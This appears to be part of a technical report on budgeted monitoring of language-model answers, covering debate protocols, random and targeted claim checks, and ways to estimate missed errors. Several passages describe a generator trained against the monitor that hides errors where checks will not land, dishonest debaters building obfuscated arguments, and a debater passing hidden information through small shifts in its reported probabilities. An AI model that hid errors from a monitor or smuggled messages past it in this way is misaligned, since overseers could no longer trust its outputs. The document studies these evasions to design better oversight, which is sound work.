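Suppose a job candidate scores 6 in mathematics and 2 in coding, and wants the firm to believe the total is high. The firm asks for both scores, then tests one skill, with a probability equal to that skill's share of the reported total. An honest candidate gets credit for 8. A candidate who claims 6 and 6 gets credit for 12 if the firm tests mathematics and for nothing if it tests coding. The two tests are equally likely, so lying earns an average credit of 6, which is less than the 8 for honesty.

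The same rule works for any number of parts whose values simply add up. If part *i* of a report is worth *v<sub>i</sub>*, the receiver verifies it with probability

$$p_i=\frac{v_i}{v_1+\cdots+v_n}.$$

Suppose a report has three parts worth 50, 30 and 20, and the sender invented the second. The receiver verifies that part 30% of the time and then gives no credit for any of the report. The other 70% of the time, the sender gets 100. The average is 70, the same as the sender would have earned by leaving out the invented part. One check thus removes the gain from every possible lie, because each lie puts the credit for the true parts at risk. But this lie only breaks even, so a small extra reward for lying would make it worthwhile.

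Carroll and Egorov prove that a single check can also reveal everything when each further strength adds less than the one before, but not when the strengths together are worth more than the sum of their separate values. Suppose the candidate's value is the lower of two scores. Someone with scores of 0 and 1 has no value to the firm if honest, and so has nothing to lose by claiming 1 and 1. The firm would have to test the first skill every time to deter that person and the second skill every time to deter someone with scores of 1 and 0, but it can test only one skill per candidate. An instruction such as "50 mg twice a day for adults with healthy kidneys" may be such a case, since a reader will follow it only if they believe the amount, the frequency and the patient group.

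### Letting another strong model choose the claim

Random selection doesn't use the content of the claims. Another strong model could read the answer and flag the claim that is probably false. The monitor would then check only that claim.

This is the idea behind debate, which *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed as a way to train models on questions too hard for people to judge. Two models answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a weaker judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each benefits from exposing the other's errors. The proposal depends on the hypothesis that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

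The debaters narrow their dispute until the judge has only one small step to check. Irving and colleagues use the example of counting prime numbers. In a small version, Alice claims that there are seven primes below 16, when there are six:

1. She has to divide the seven between the two halves of the range, and claims four below 8 and three from 8 to 15. Bob disputes the upper half, which contains only 11 and 13.
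2. She claims one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15. Bob disputes the second group.
3. She claims one prime in 12–13 and one in 14–15. Bob disputes the second pair.
4. She claims that 14 is not prime and 15 is. Bob disputes 15.

The judge only has to notice that 15 is 3 × 5. Each round halves the range, so 20 rounds are enough for a million numbers.

Irving and colleagues prove that, if both debaters play perfectly, a judge capable only of fast computations can correctly solve any problem in PSPACE. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. The theorem puts no limit on the debaters' computing power. In an experiment with images of handwritten digits, the judge was a classifier that saw only six pixels of each image. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two competing agents chose the pixels.

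### Flaws that neither side can find

Real debaters have limited computing power, and a dishonest one can exploit this. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe debates on physics questions between people, with human judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument that both sides knew was wrong, but neither could find the mistake. They call this an obfuscated argument. As a simple illustration, suppose a quick test has shown that a very large number is not prime. The dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some value *X*, and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but the opponent can't tell which without finding a factor, which is far harder than running the test.

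An honest argument can look the same to a judge as a dishonest one, because both may have dozens of steps and the opponent can always say that one step is probably wrong. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge may be able to trust only arguments whose flaws, if any, random checking would find. Such an argument is either short or robust enough to fail only if many of its steps are wrong.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, respond by giving the opponent an easier job. A prover splits its claim into subclaims, and an estimator gives the probability that each one is true. The prover picks a subclaim and states whether the estimate is too high, too low or about right. The prover then splits that subclaim, and the process repeats until a person judges the last one. The prover earns points for spotting errors in the estimates,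 with more points for larger errors.

Suppose the prover has included one false subclaim among ten, and neither side knows which it is. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever one the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 0.1, and by only 0.01 after another similar round. The prover therefore gains almost nothing from a flaw that it can't locate.

Under the main theorem, an honest prover can win if it can answer its own subclaims and its argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the subclaims' probabilities cannot greatly change the conclusion. An argument that is correct but not stable loses. Against a dishonest prover, some estimator does well on average over many questions, using computation not too far beyond the prover's. But the bound on that computation includes a factor of 2<sup>3*q*</sup> for *q* subclaims per step, which is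 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. An earlier version of the theorem was wrong because it defined stability incorrectly, which the current version corrects.

The newest debate protocol in this line, from *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), returns to random checks. The opponent can win at once by showing that the conclusion is too sensitive to small errors. Otherwise it draws a subclaim at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, so it doesn't need to know which subclaim is false.

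Suppose a claim is true if most published papers support it, and the prover states that two-thirds do. If the claim is false, the prover must have misreported at least a sixth of all the papers, which is a quarter of those it counted as support. Checking one random paper from those counted as support then finds a misreported one at least one time in four. But if a conclusion needs all *n* steps to be true, a single false step overturns it, and checking one random step finds that step only one time in *n*.

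Li and colleagues express this as a sensitivity ρ, which is 4 in the first case and *n* in the second. If the debaters split claims *d* times, one run of the protocol catches a false conclusion with probability at least

$$\rho^{-d}.$$

With ρ = 4 and two rounds of splitting, each run has a 1 in 16 chance of catching it, so the judge would need 47 runs to be 95% sure of doing so. The guarantee holds for every question, not only on average. The paper also proves that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box that only answers questions.

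The medicine answer is an example of the unfavourable case. It is free of errors only if all 40 assertions are true, and if just one is false, a single random check has a 1 in 40 chance of finding it. The favourable numbers apply when many pieces of evidence support one conclusion, such as "most trials of X found fewer headaches".

Much less has been tested in experiments than has been proved. Li and colleagues cite three earlier studies of debates between language models, which gave some evidence that debate helps certain weak judges. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave training language models with their protocol to future work. None of this research compares letting an opponent choose the claims with ranking them or drawing them at random, on the same checking budget.

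An opponent has one advantage over both, because it can object to something that no sentence states. Barnes and Christiano found that dishonest debaters could mislead while making only true claims, so they let the other side dispute whether the claims supported the answer. In the medicine answer, an opponent could object that nothing shows X stopped the headaches. Such objections don't stop every kind of slanted presentation. Holland, Zhu and Xue (*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, 2026) point out that a debater can argue honestly for the right verdict and still choose which true claims to present, and in what order. In their model, a debater shifts its reported probabilities by amounts too small to affect the verdict, but over many rounds these shifts can convey a lot of information about an unrelated question.

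### Unfinished text, unreliable checks and no penalty

All of these models start from a complete statement. Carroll and Egorov's rule depends on each claim's share of the whole report, which a monitor cannot calculate after reading 10 claims out of 40. The monitor can instead decide at random whether to check each claim as it appears, and these decisions should be independent. If it checked exactly one claim in each block of ten, a generator that received a correction to the third claim could predict that the next seven would not be checked.

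Unreliable checks weaken the results further. In the ranking example, a check caught a false dose 80% of the time but a false statement about interactions only 20% of the time. At those rates, the best random mix in the two-claim game checks the dose 57% of the time and leaves an expected harm of 54.8. Always checking the dose leaves 60, so choosing at random reduces harm very little when one of the checks usually fails.

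False alarms limit how harsh the penalty can be. If the monitor discards the whole answer after one failed check and wrongly rejects 5% of true claims, then with 12 checks it would discard 46% of error-free answers. Similarly, Carroll and Egorov acknowledge that a receiver that assumes the worst will treat a sender's small, honest mistake about its own abilities as a lie. They also describe a version without this punishment, in which the receiver works out the remaining scores from the one it tested and the sender's chosen test probabilities. In an example with slightly noisy tests, the receiver can still learn almost everything.

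It is also unclear how much a failed check penalizes a generator. During training, it can lower the reward for the entire answer. After training, a correction usually just removes the false claim. That is closer to Glazer and Rubinstein's model, where random checks limit the damage but do not stop the speaker from trying to mislead. If the generator gives the wrong dose by mistake, no penalty would have deterred it, but a random check can still catch the error.

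A generator that does have something to lose might write more vaguely instead of more truthfully. *Public Persuasion with Endogenous Fact-Checking* (2025) presents a model in which a sender gives the public less precise information when verification is easier, although models with a single receiver predict otherwise.

At Fable 5.2 prices, an opponent can read the 745-token medicine answer and write a 50-token objection for about 0.8 cents, roughly a quarter of the cost of writing the answer. Hidden reasoning and rereading the text as it grows would add to that. A full debate needs several rounds, and the later ones may come after the reader has seen the claim. An opponent that is a copy of the generator may also share its false belief about the dose and raise no objection. A single objection is therefore more useful for suggesting where to make a targeted check than for replacing the other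 checks.

### Reserving three of the twelve checks

A reasonable rule for a budget of 12 checks is to use nine on the claims with the highest priority scores and about three on randomly chosen claims from the rest. If there are 40 claims, 31 remain for random checking, and the monitor can check each with 10% probability. The number of random checks will vary between answers, but the budget should hold on average. A strict limit of three per answer would leave the end of some answers with no random checks.

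The monitor should draw claims with an ordinary random number generator, since another model might predict a language model's "random" choices. Harmful claims can have a higher chance of being drawn, as in the two-claim game, but every claim should have some chance because the harm estimates are crude. The monitor can also use one of the three checks on a random pair of neighbouring sentences. In a 28-sentence answer, this gives the false causal link a 1-in-27 chance of being checked, even if the extractor never lists it.

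The table shows what different splits would achieve if all the random checks went to listed claims. It assumes that 25% of targeted checks land on an error, the ceiling calculated earlier for a weak screening score, and that a check always recognises an error it lands on. In the last column, the generator has deliberately placed an error where the ranking will not select it.

| Targeted checks | Random checks | Errors found if the generator ignores the checks | Chance of catching a hidden error |
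|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 3.0 | 0% |
| 9 | 3 | 2.4 | 10% |
| 6 | 6 | 1.9 | 18% |
| 0 | 12 | 1.2 | 30% |

Reserving three checks per answer for random claims leaves three fewer targeted checks, which would have found about 0.6 of an error. The real loss is probably smaller, because the reserve replaces checks on the three lowest-ranked of the monitor's 12 targets. A 10% chance of catching a hidden error gives little protection in any one answer. But if the generator hid four errors in every answer, the random checks would find at least one in about a third of answers, and almost certainly within ten answers. The same checks help to estimate how many errors the monitor misses. Three is a sensible reserve for a generator that has trained against the monitor. If the generator has never received feedback from the monitor, a designer could reserve only one check and keep 11 targeted ones.

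## Measuring how much was checked and how much was missed

Suppose the extractor lists 36 of the medicine answer's 40 assertions, and the monitor selects 12 of the 36 for checking. It finds enough evidence to settle nine of the 12, and it recognises 80% of errors when the evidence is sufficient. Four measures describe this result:

| Measure | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction coverage | Share of all claims that the extractor lists | 36 of 40, or 90% |
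| Checking coverage | Share of all claims that receive a check | 12 of 40, or 30% |
| Harm-weighted coverage | Checked claims' share of the harm that all the claims could do if false | Depends on which 12 |
| Detection rate | Share of all errors that the monitor catches | 18%, if errors are like other claims |

Extraction coverage here counts whole assertions, while the measure used for Claimify counts smaller elements. The denominator for checking coverage should include the claims that the extractor missed. Otherwise, a poor extractor improves the score. For example, 12 checks cover 33% of a list of 36 claims, but 55% of the 22 that VeriScore would list. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026) makes the same point about accuracy scores for claims, whose denominator depends on how a system splits the text and what it filters out.

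Harm-weighted coverage is the checked claims' share of the total harm value. With the earlier harm values of 100 for the dose, 60 for the interactions and 20 for the trial, plus 40 for the false causal link and 5 for each of the other 36 claims, the total is 400. A monitor that checks the dose, the trial and ten minor claims has a harm-weighted coverage of 170/400, or 43%. If it checks 12 minor claims instead, its harm-weighted coverage is 15%, although its checking coverage is 30% in both cases. The weights should not include the monitor's own estimates of which claims are probably false, because a monitor with bad estimates would then score well for following them.

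High coverage by one measure can hide a gap in another. *High-Coverage Blind Spots in Online Abuse Monitoring* (2026) describes a watch list of 25 accounts that had received 76% of all flagged replies. A second list of 25, chosen by the share of each account's replies that were flagged, had a flagging rate about 1.8 times as high in new data. The first list favoured busy accounts and left out some smaller ones with higher flagging rates.

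### From coverage to detection

If errors pass through the stages at the same rates as other claims, the detection rate is

$$0.9 \times \tfrac{1}{3} \times 0.75 \times 0.8 = 0.18.$$

The monitor catches an average of 0.72 of the four errors, or 18%, and 3.28 reach the reader. Doubling the number of checks would raise the catch rate to 36%, provided that evidence is as easy to find for the extra claims. Perfect recognition would raise it only to 22.5%. Listing all 40 assertions would not change the rate, because the 12 checks would cover 12 of 40 claims instead of 12 of 36. Better extraction helps only if the ranking picks the newly listed errors more often than other claims.

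The calculation fails when errors cluster. The monitor catches none of the four errors if they are all among the 28 unchecked claims, but catches 3.2 on average, or 80%, if they are all among the nine claims with sufficient evidence. Extraction coverage, checking coverage and the share of settled checks are the same in both cases. An accurate calculation needs the rate at which *errors* pass each stage, but the log contains only the rates for claims in general. Confident mistakes, implied claims and training against the monitor are all reasons to expect a higher error rate among unchecked claims than among claims overall.

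Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, give an exact formula for what selection leaves behind. If a share π<sub>0</sub> of all items are wrong, and the monitor selects a share *b* of the items, which contains a share *R* of the errors, the error rate among unselected items is

$$\pi_0\,\frac{1-R}{1-b}.$$

In the medicine answer, π<sub>0</sub> is 10% and *b* is 30%. If the selected claims contain 30% of the errors, the unselected ones still have an error rate of 10%. The rate falls to 3.6% if the monitor selects three of the four errors, and rises to 14.3% if it selects none.

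Gulati and Wunder also show why the AUC figures common in this field are of little use for judging performance on a small budget. AUC depends on the share of errors selected, averaged over every possible budget, so a budget that covers 80% of the answers counts as much as one that covers 5%. They ranked a model's answers in two ways, by the probability the model gave to "yes" when asked whether the answer was right and by a probe trained on its internal state. With Qwen2.5 on school mathematics, the AUCs did not differ measurably, but with a budget to review 5% of the answers, the probe's ranking included 9.3 percentage points more of the errors. A designer who can run only 12 checks should therefore compare monitors by the share of errors each selects within those 12.

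Reading a sample of the claims that the monitor flagged measures precision, the share of flags that are right, but does not reveal misses. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) examines a language model's labels for job postings. When the model labelled a posting "remote", it was almost always right. But in groups of postings where remote work was likely, up to 26% of those without the label were also remote, and a check of only the labelled postings would not have found them.

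### What a successful check is worth

Readers may also want to know whether the whole answer is reliable. Bańka and Chudziak define the Predictive Value of Pass (PVP) as the probability that a text contains no false claims, given that none of the checked claims failed. In their model, a good text has no false claims, and a bad one has *f* false claims among *n*. The monitor checks *b* claims at random and never makes a mistake.

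A good text always passes. A bad text passes only if all *b* checked claims come from its *n* − *f* true ones, which has probability

$$q=\frac{\binom{n-f}{b}}{\binom{n}{b}}.$$

If *p* is the probability that the text is good before any checks, Bayes' rule gives

$$\text{PVP}=\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\,q}.$$

Suppose a text has 40 claims, two of them false, and five are checked at random. The text passes if both false claims are among the 35 unchecked ones, so *q* is 35/40 × 34/39, or 0.763. If good and bad texts are equally common, PVP is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.763), or 0.567. Five successful checks therefore raise confidence in the text only from 50% to 57%.

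Adding true claims makes a bad text more likely to pass, and makes the pass worth less. Bańka and Chudziak tested this by assembling texts from FEVEROUS, a set of claims with evidence from Wikipedia's text and tables, and using the dataset's labels as perfect checks. With two false claims and five checks, the results for the shortest and longest texts were:

| | 10 claims | 80 claims |
|---|---|---|
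| Checking coverage | 50% | 6.25% |
| Bad texts that passed | 22.0% | 88.0% |
| All texts that passed | 61.0% | 94.0% |
| PVP | 0.820 | 0.532 |

The pass rate rose from 61% to 94%, and an operator who watched only that number might have concluded that the texts were improving. With five false claims instead of two, PVP fell from 0.997 to 0.581. When one claim in five was false, so that the number of false claims grew with the text, PVP fell only from 0.819 to 0.761. Long texts with a few errors are therefore the hardest to certify, and a strong generator tends to write such texts.

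To keep PVP at 0.8 with two false claims, the monitor must check 5 of 10 claims or 40 of 80. For 0.9, it must check 7 of 10 or 53 of 80. For a text of 40 claims, the formula gives 20 checks for a PVP of 0.8 and 27 for 0.9. The right target depends on the harm *L* from relying on a bad text and the benefit *V* from relying on a good one. A pass justifies relying on the text only when PVP is at least *L*/(*V* + *L*), so a target of 0.8 suits cases where the harm is four times the benefit.

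A bad medical answer with four false claims would pass 12 perfect random checks 22% of the time, and PVP would be 0.82. If the generator added 40 true but trivial statements, the answer would pass 51% of the time and PVP would fall to 0.66, because the same four errors would be spread over twice as many claims. Bańka and Chudziak recommend either more checks for longer texts or a limit on length.

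Real checks miss some errors, which makes a pass even less informative. In the medicine example, a check on a false claim exposes it only 60% of the time (0.75 × 0.8). A bad answer then passes about 44% of the time, and PVP is 0.69 instead of 0.82. Good ranking would make a pass more informative, because it finds errors more often than random choice does. PVP also counts a trivial error the same as a dangerous one, so it cannot replace the harm-weighted measure.

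### Planting known errors

The detection rate requires an estimate of the errors that nobody found. One way to get it is to plant errors and count how many the monitor catches:

1. Take answers that experts have already checked and corrected.
2. Insert errors of several types at recorded places, such as an invented trial, a wrong dose, or two true sentences that imply a false cause.
3. Run the whole system on these answers, including extraction and ranking. Sending the planted claims straight to the verifier would test only the last stage.
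4. Divide the number of real errors the monitor catches in ordinary answers by the share of planted errors it caught.

Suppose the monitor catches 40 of 100 planted errors and finds 72 real errors in 100 ordinary answers. If it catches real errors at the same 40% rate, the estimated total is 72/0.4, or 180 real errors, of which it missed 108. If it catches only 18% of real errors, as in the calculation above, the total is 400 and it missed 328.

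Planted errors are often easier to catch than real ones, so testing with them tends to underestimate how many errors a checker misses. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on Japanese newspaper articles in which a program had replaced words and numbers. The model's F1 for marking the incorrect words was 52.0% on these planted errors and 16.9% on 147 real errors that the newspaper had later corrected. The model had no outside sources, and many of the real errors probably required background knowledge that wasn't in the article. People made the real errors, so the gap may be different for a language model's mistakes.

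*HalluPeer* (2026) found that planted errors were less of a problem as training data. It trained a 32-billion-parameter model only on errors planted in reviews of scientific papers, then ran the model on 1,161 real reviews. The model flagged all 20 reviews in which two experts had found an error, along with 252 others. Claude Opus 4.7, with no special training, flagged 17 of the 20 and only three others. Because there were only 20 such reviews, the 95% intervals for the share caught are wide, at 83–100% for the trained model and 62–97% for Claude. These shares don't account for errors that the experts overlooked.

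The measured detection rate also depends on the mix of planted errors. In a small test in *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026), a model found 9 of 12 absurd insertions but only 6 of 12 plausible reversals of meaning. A designer should estimate the rate for each type of error and weight it by how common that type is in real answers. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) treats repeated tests of the same planted error as one cluster, which avoids counting them as independent evidence.

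The generator itself may be a better source of test errors. Belikova and Rykov describe a dataset whose makers withheld the context needed to answer each question so that models would make mistakes. For the medicine answer, a designer could hide the drug's label from the generator and have experts find the resulting errors. These would look more natural than planted errors, but they would over-represent mistakes caused by a missing label.

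Planted errors can also change how human checkers behave. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found in a field experiment that the share of positive cases among known-answer items affected how workers judged other items. It recommends keeping errors at their natural frequency in the set used for measurement and using a separate set for training.

### Sampling the claims that the monitor skipped

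An operator can also look for missed errors directly, by sending a random sample of unselected claims to a strong checker:

1. Give every unselected claim a known chance of a strong check, above zero, and record it.
2. Draw the sample with a random number generator.
3. Count each error found as 1 divided by its claim's chance of selection.

The estimated number of missed errors is

$$\hat M=\sum_{i\ \text{found}}\frac{1}{\pi_i},$$

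where π<sub>i</sub> is the chance that claim *i* had of entering the sample. Statisticians call this a Horvitz–Thompson estimate. An error found with a 9% chance stands for about 11 errors, since roughly ten others like it escaped the draw.

The reserve of about three random checks per answer can supply the sample for estimating missed errors. Suppose the monitor makes nine targeted checks in each of 100 answers, leaving 2,700 listed claims that were not selected for those checks. It then gives 300 potentially harmful claims a 30% chance of being checked and the other 2,400 a 9% chance, which comes to about 306 strong checks. If these find nine errors in each group, the estimate is 9/0.3 + 9/0.09, or 130 missed errors, with a 95% interval from about 66 to 194. Ignoring the weights would give 159, because potentially harmful claims are overrepresented in the sample and are wrong more often.

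The estimate is unbiased if the strong checker is always right. Extreme weights increase its variance, as *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) notes. An error found in a claim that had a 1% chance of being checked, for example, would add 100 to the estimated total. The detection rate is also slightly biased in small samples because it is a ratio of estimated counts. *AMLworld-Compact* (2026) gives the same warning about precision, which is another such ratio. Kiyani and colleagues also use random strong checks in Selective Strong Verification, where the checks help adjust thresholds.

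The checker's false alarms can cause a much larger bias. Suppose the strong checker catches 90% of errors and wrongly rejects 5% of true claims. With 130 real errors among the 2,700 claims, it would point to 117 real errors and 128 imaginary ones, so the estimate would be about 245. If *m* is the measured error rate, *r* the share of errors the checker catches and *f* its false-alarm rate, the corrected rate is

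$$\frac{m-f}{r-f}.$$

Here that is (0.091 − 0.05)/0.85, or 4.8%, which brings the estimate back to 130.

The operator must measure *r* and *f* again after changing the generator. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) shows that a judge's error rates can depend on the work it evaluates, so rates measured on one agent may be wrong for another. If the strong checker is a language model and nobody corrects for its mistakes, the sample measures what that model labels an error. *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (2026) explicitly treats labels from an expert-validated model as the reference.

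This sample still omits the roughly 400 assertions that the extractor never listed. To cover them, the operator can sample sentences and pairs of neighbouring sentences from the full text and have a person look for stated and implied claims. The sample should also include claims that the monitor checked and approved, since some of those approvals are wrong.

### Comparing what two monitors find

Capture-recapture uses the overlap between two searches to estimate what both missed. Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, trace it to 1896, when Petersen used it to estimate how many fish migrated into a Danish fjord. If a second catch contains many fish marked in the first, the population is probably small. The steps for errors are similar:

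1. Let two monitors search the same answers without access to each other's results.
2. Have a strong checker remove false alarms, which would inflate the estimate.
3. Count the errors that each monitor found (*n*<sub>1</sub> and *n*<sub>2</sub>) and those that both found (*m*).

The simplest estimate of the total is *n*<sub>1</sub>*n*<sub>2</sub>/*m*. Chapman's version works better with small numbers:

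$$\hat N=\frac{(n_1+1)(n_2+1)}{m+1}-1.$$

Suppose one monitor finds 60 errors in 100 answers, the other finds 50, and 20 of the errors are found by both. Together they have found 90 different errors. The estimated total is 61 × 51/21 − 1, or 147, which leaves about 57 that neither found. The 95% interval for the total is 109 to 186.

The method assumes that an error found by one monitor is no more likely to be found by the other. This is rarely true, because some errors are easier for any monitor to find. For example, suppose a text has 200 errors, half of them easy and half hard, and each monitor independently finds 50% of the easy ones and 5% of the hard ones. Each then finds 55 errors, with about 25 in common, so the simple formula estimates a total of 120. That implies both monitors missed about 35 errors, when they actually missed about 115.

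Shared difficulty therefore makes the estimate too low. *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) applied Chapman's formula to two automatic filters and, for this reason, treats the result as a diagnostic rather than a population total. Webster and Kemp also found that the standard estimates are often too small for mathematical reasons, even when the searches are independent.

*Utilizing a Capture-Recapture Strategy to Accelerate Infectious Disease Surveillance* (2023) addresses this problem by replacing one of the two searches with a random sample. Suppose a strong checker examines a random tenth of all claims and finds 40 errors, eight of which the monitor had already caught. The monitor's detection rate is then about 20%, so if it caught 72 errors in all, the total is about 360. Easy and hard errors are equally likely to enter the sample, so differences in difficulty distort the estimate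 only if the strong checker also misses hard errors.

### When monitors agree on the same mistake

Agreement between monitors may be very weak evidence that few errors remain, because monitors can make the same mistakes. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) show this with a simulation in *VSTRESS*. They gave each of 512 items five verdicts, each wrong about 36% of the time, and took the majority. They then made four of the verdicts copy the first with increasing probability. This made the verdicts more dependent on each other but left each one's error rate about the same.

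| Chance that four verdicts copy the first | Accuracy gained by voting | Items on which at least four verdicts agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 11.0 points | 47% |
| 50% | 6.0 points | 73% |
| 100% | 0 points | 100% |

Agreement was highest when the extra verdicts were worthless. Repeated calls to real verifiers gave a similar result. Verifiers whose errors had a common cause accepted a verdict on 90% of items, and 75% of those verdicts were right. Verifiers whose errors were largely independent accepted a verdict on 59% of items, and 92% of those were right. An operator who chose between the two groups by how often they agreed would therefore pick the one whose accepted verdicts were less accurate.

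Different models make many of the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues studied over 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. The overlap can be greater on factual questions in a specialised field. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed on a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

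A standard formula converts shared errors into an effective number of independent judges. If *k* judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they are worth about

$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. Their correlation was 0.39, so they were worth 2.2 judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. When the verdict was unanimous, it was right 90.9% of the time. People often disagree about these sentences too, and Kohli took the majority of 100 annotators as correct, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings.

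The newest models' errors are no more independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Although the three models came from different companies, they were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges.

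The correlation between a frontier model and a small open model was only 0.07. This gives some support for having a small model check a large one, since the two seem to miss different things. But the small models were right only 66% of the time, and they made many errors that no strong model would make. Adding five small models to six frontier models doubled the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8 and raised the accuracy of the vote from 90.0% to 91.5%. The three frontier models from different companies still did better on their own, at 93.3%.

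Escalation also helps less when models share mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) gave three large language models the 84 cases in which a cheap judging model had been confidently wrong. The larger models repeated the error in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with an expected 121. A larger model may therefore confirm the small monitor's mistake, especially if both read the same evidence. Checking a new source, such as the drug's label, is often more useful than asking another model.

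Operators can find out how much their own monitors overlap by testing them on a small set of items with trusted answers, as Hossain and colleagues advise. The set must include difficult errors, or the test will miss the blind spots that matter most.

### What to report

One answer contains too few errors to measure a detection rate, so a report should cover many answers. If a monitor catches 72 of 400 errors in 100 answers, its detection rate is 18%, with a 95% interval of 14–22% if the errors are independent. But errors in the same answer usually share something, such as an obscure subject, that can lead the monitor to catch or miss them together. With four errors per answer and a correlation of 0.2 between whether each is caught, the interval widens to 13–23%. An operator can account for this correlation by resampling whole answers instead of single claims. If the total of 400 is itself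 an estimate, the interval must be wider. Someone who monitors the rate continuously also needs a confidence sequence, a type of interval that stays valid however often they check it.

Separate figures for each type of claim are essential, because a monitor can have a respectable average and never catch a false causal link. Even zero catches in 20 planted links leave some doubt, since the true rate could be as high as 14%. The template below uses invented results for 100 medicine answers, with 12 checks in each:

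| Entry | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim types | Errors caught, by type and by how the tester obtained them | Planted doses: 12 of 20; planted causal links: 0 of 20 |
| Position in the text | Checking coverage in each third of the answer | 42%, 33% and 15% |
| Delay | Time from the end of a claim to its verdict, and errors caught only after the reader saw them | Median 1.1 seconds, slowest 5% over 4 seconds; 25 of 72 errors |
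| Undecided checks | How many, and what the system did with them | 300 of 1,200, all left in the text without a note |
| False alarms | True claims rejected, and what happened to the text | 40 of 810; 31 warnings and 9 rewrites |
| Uncertainty | Interval, method and generator version | Detection rate 18% (13–23%), from resampling whole answers |
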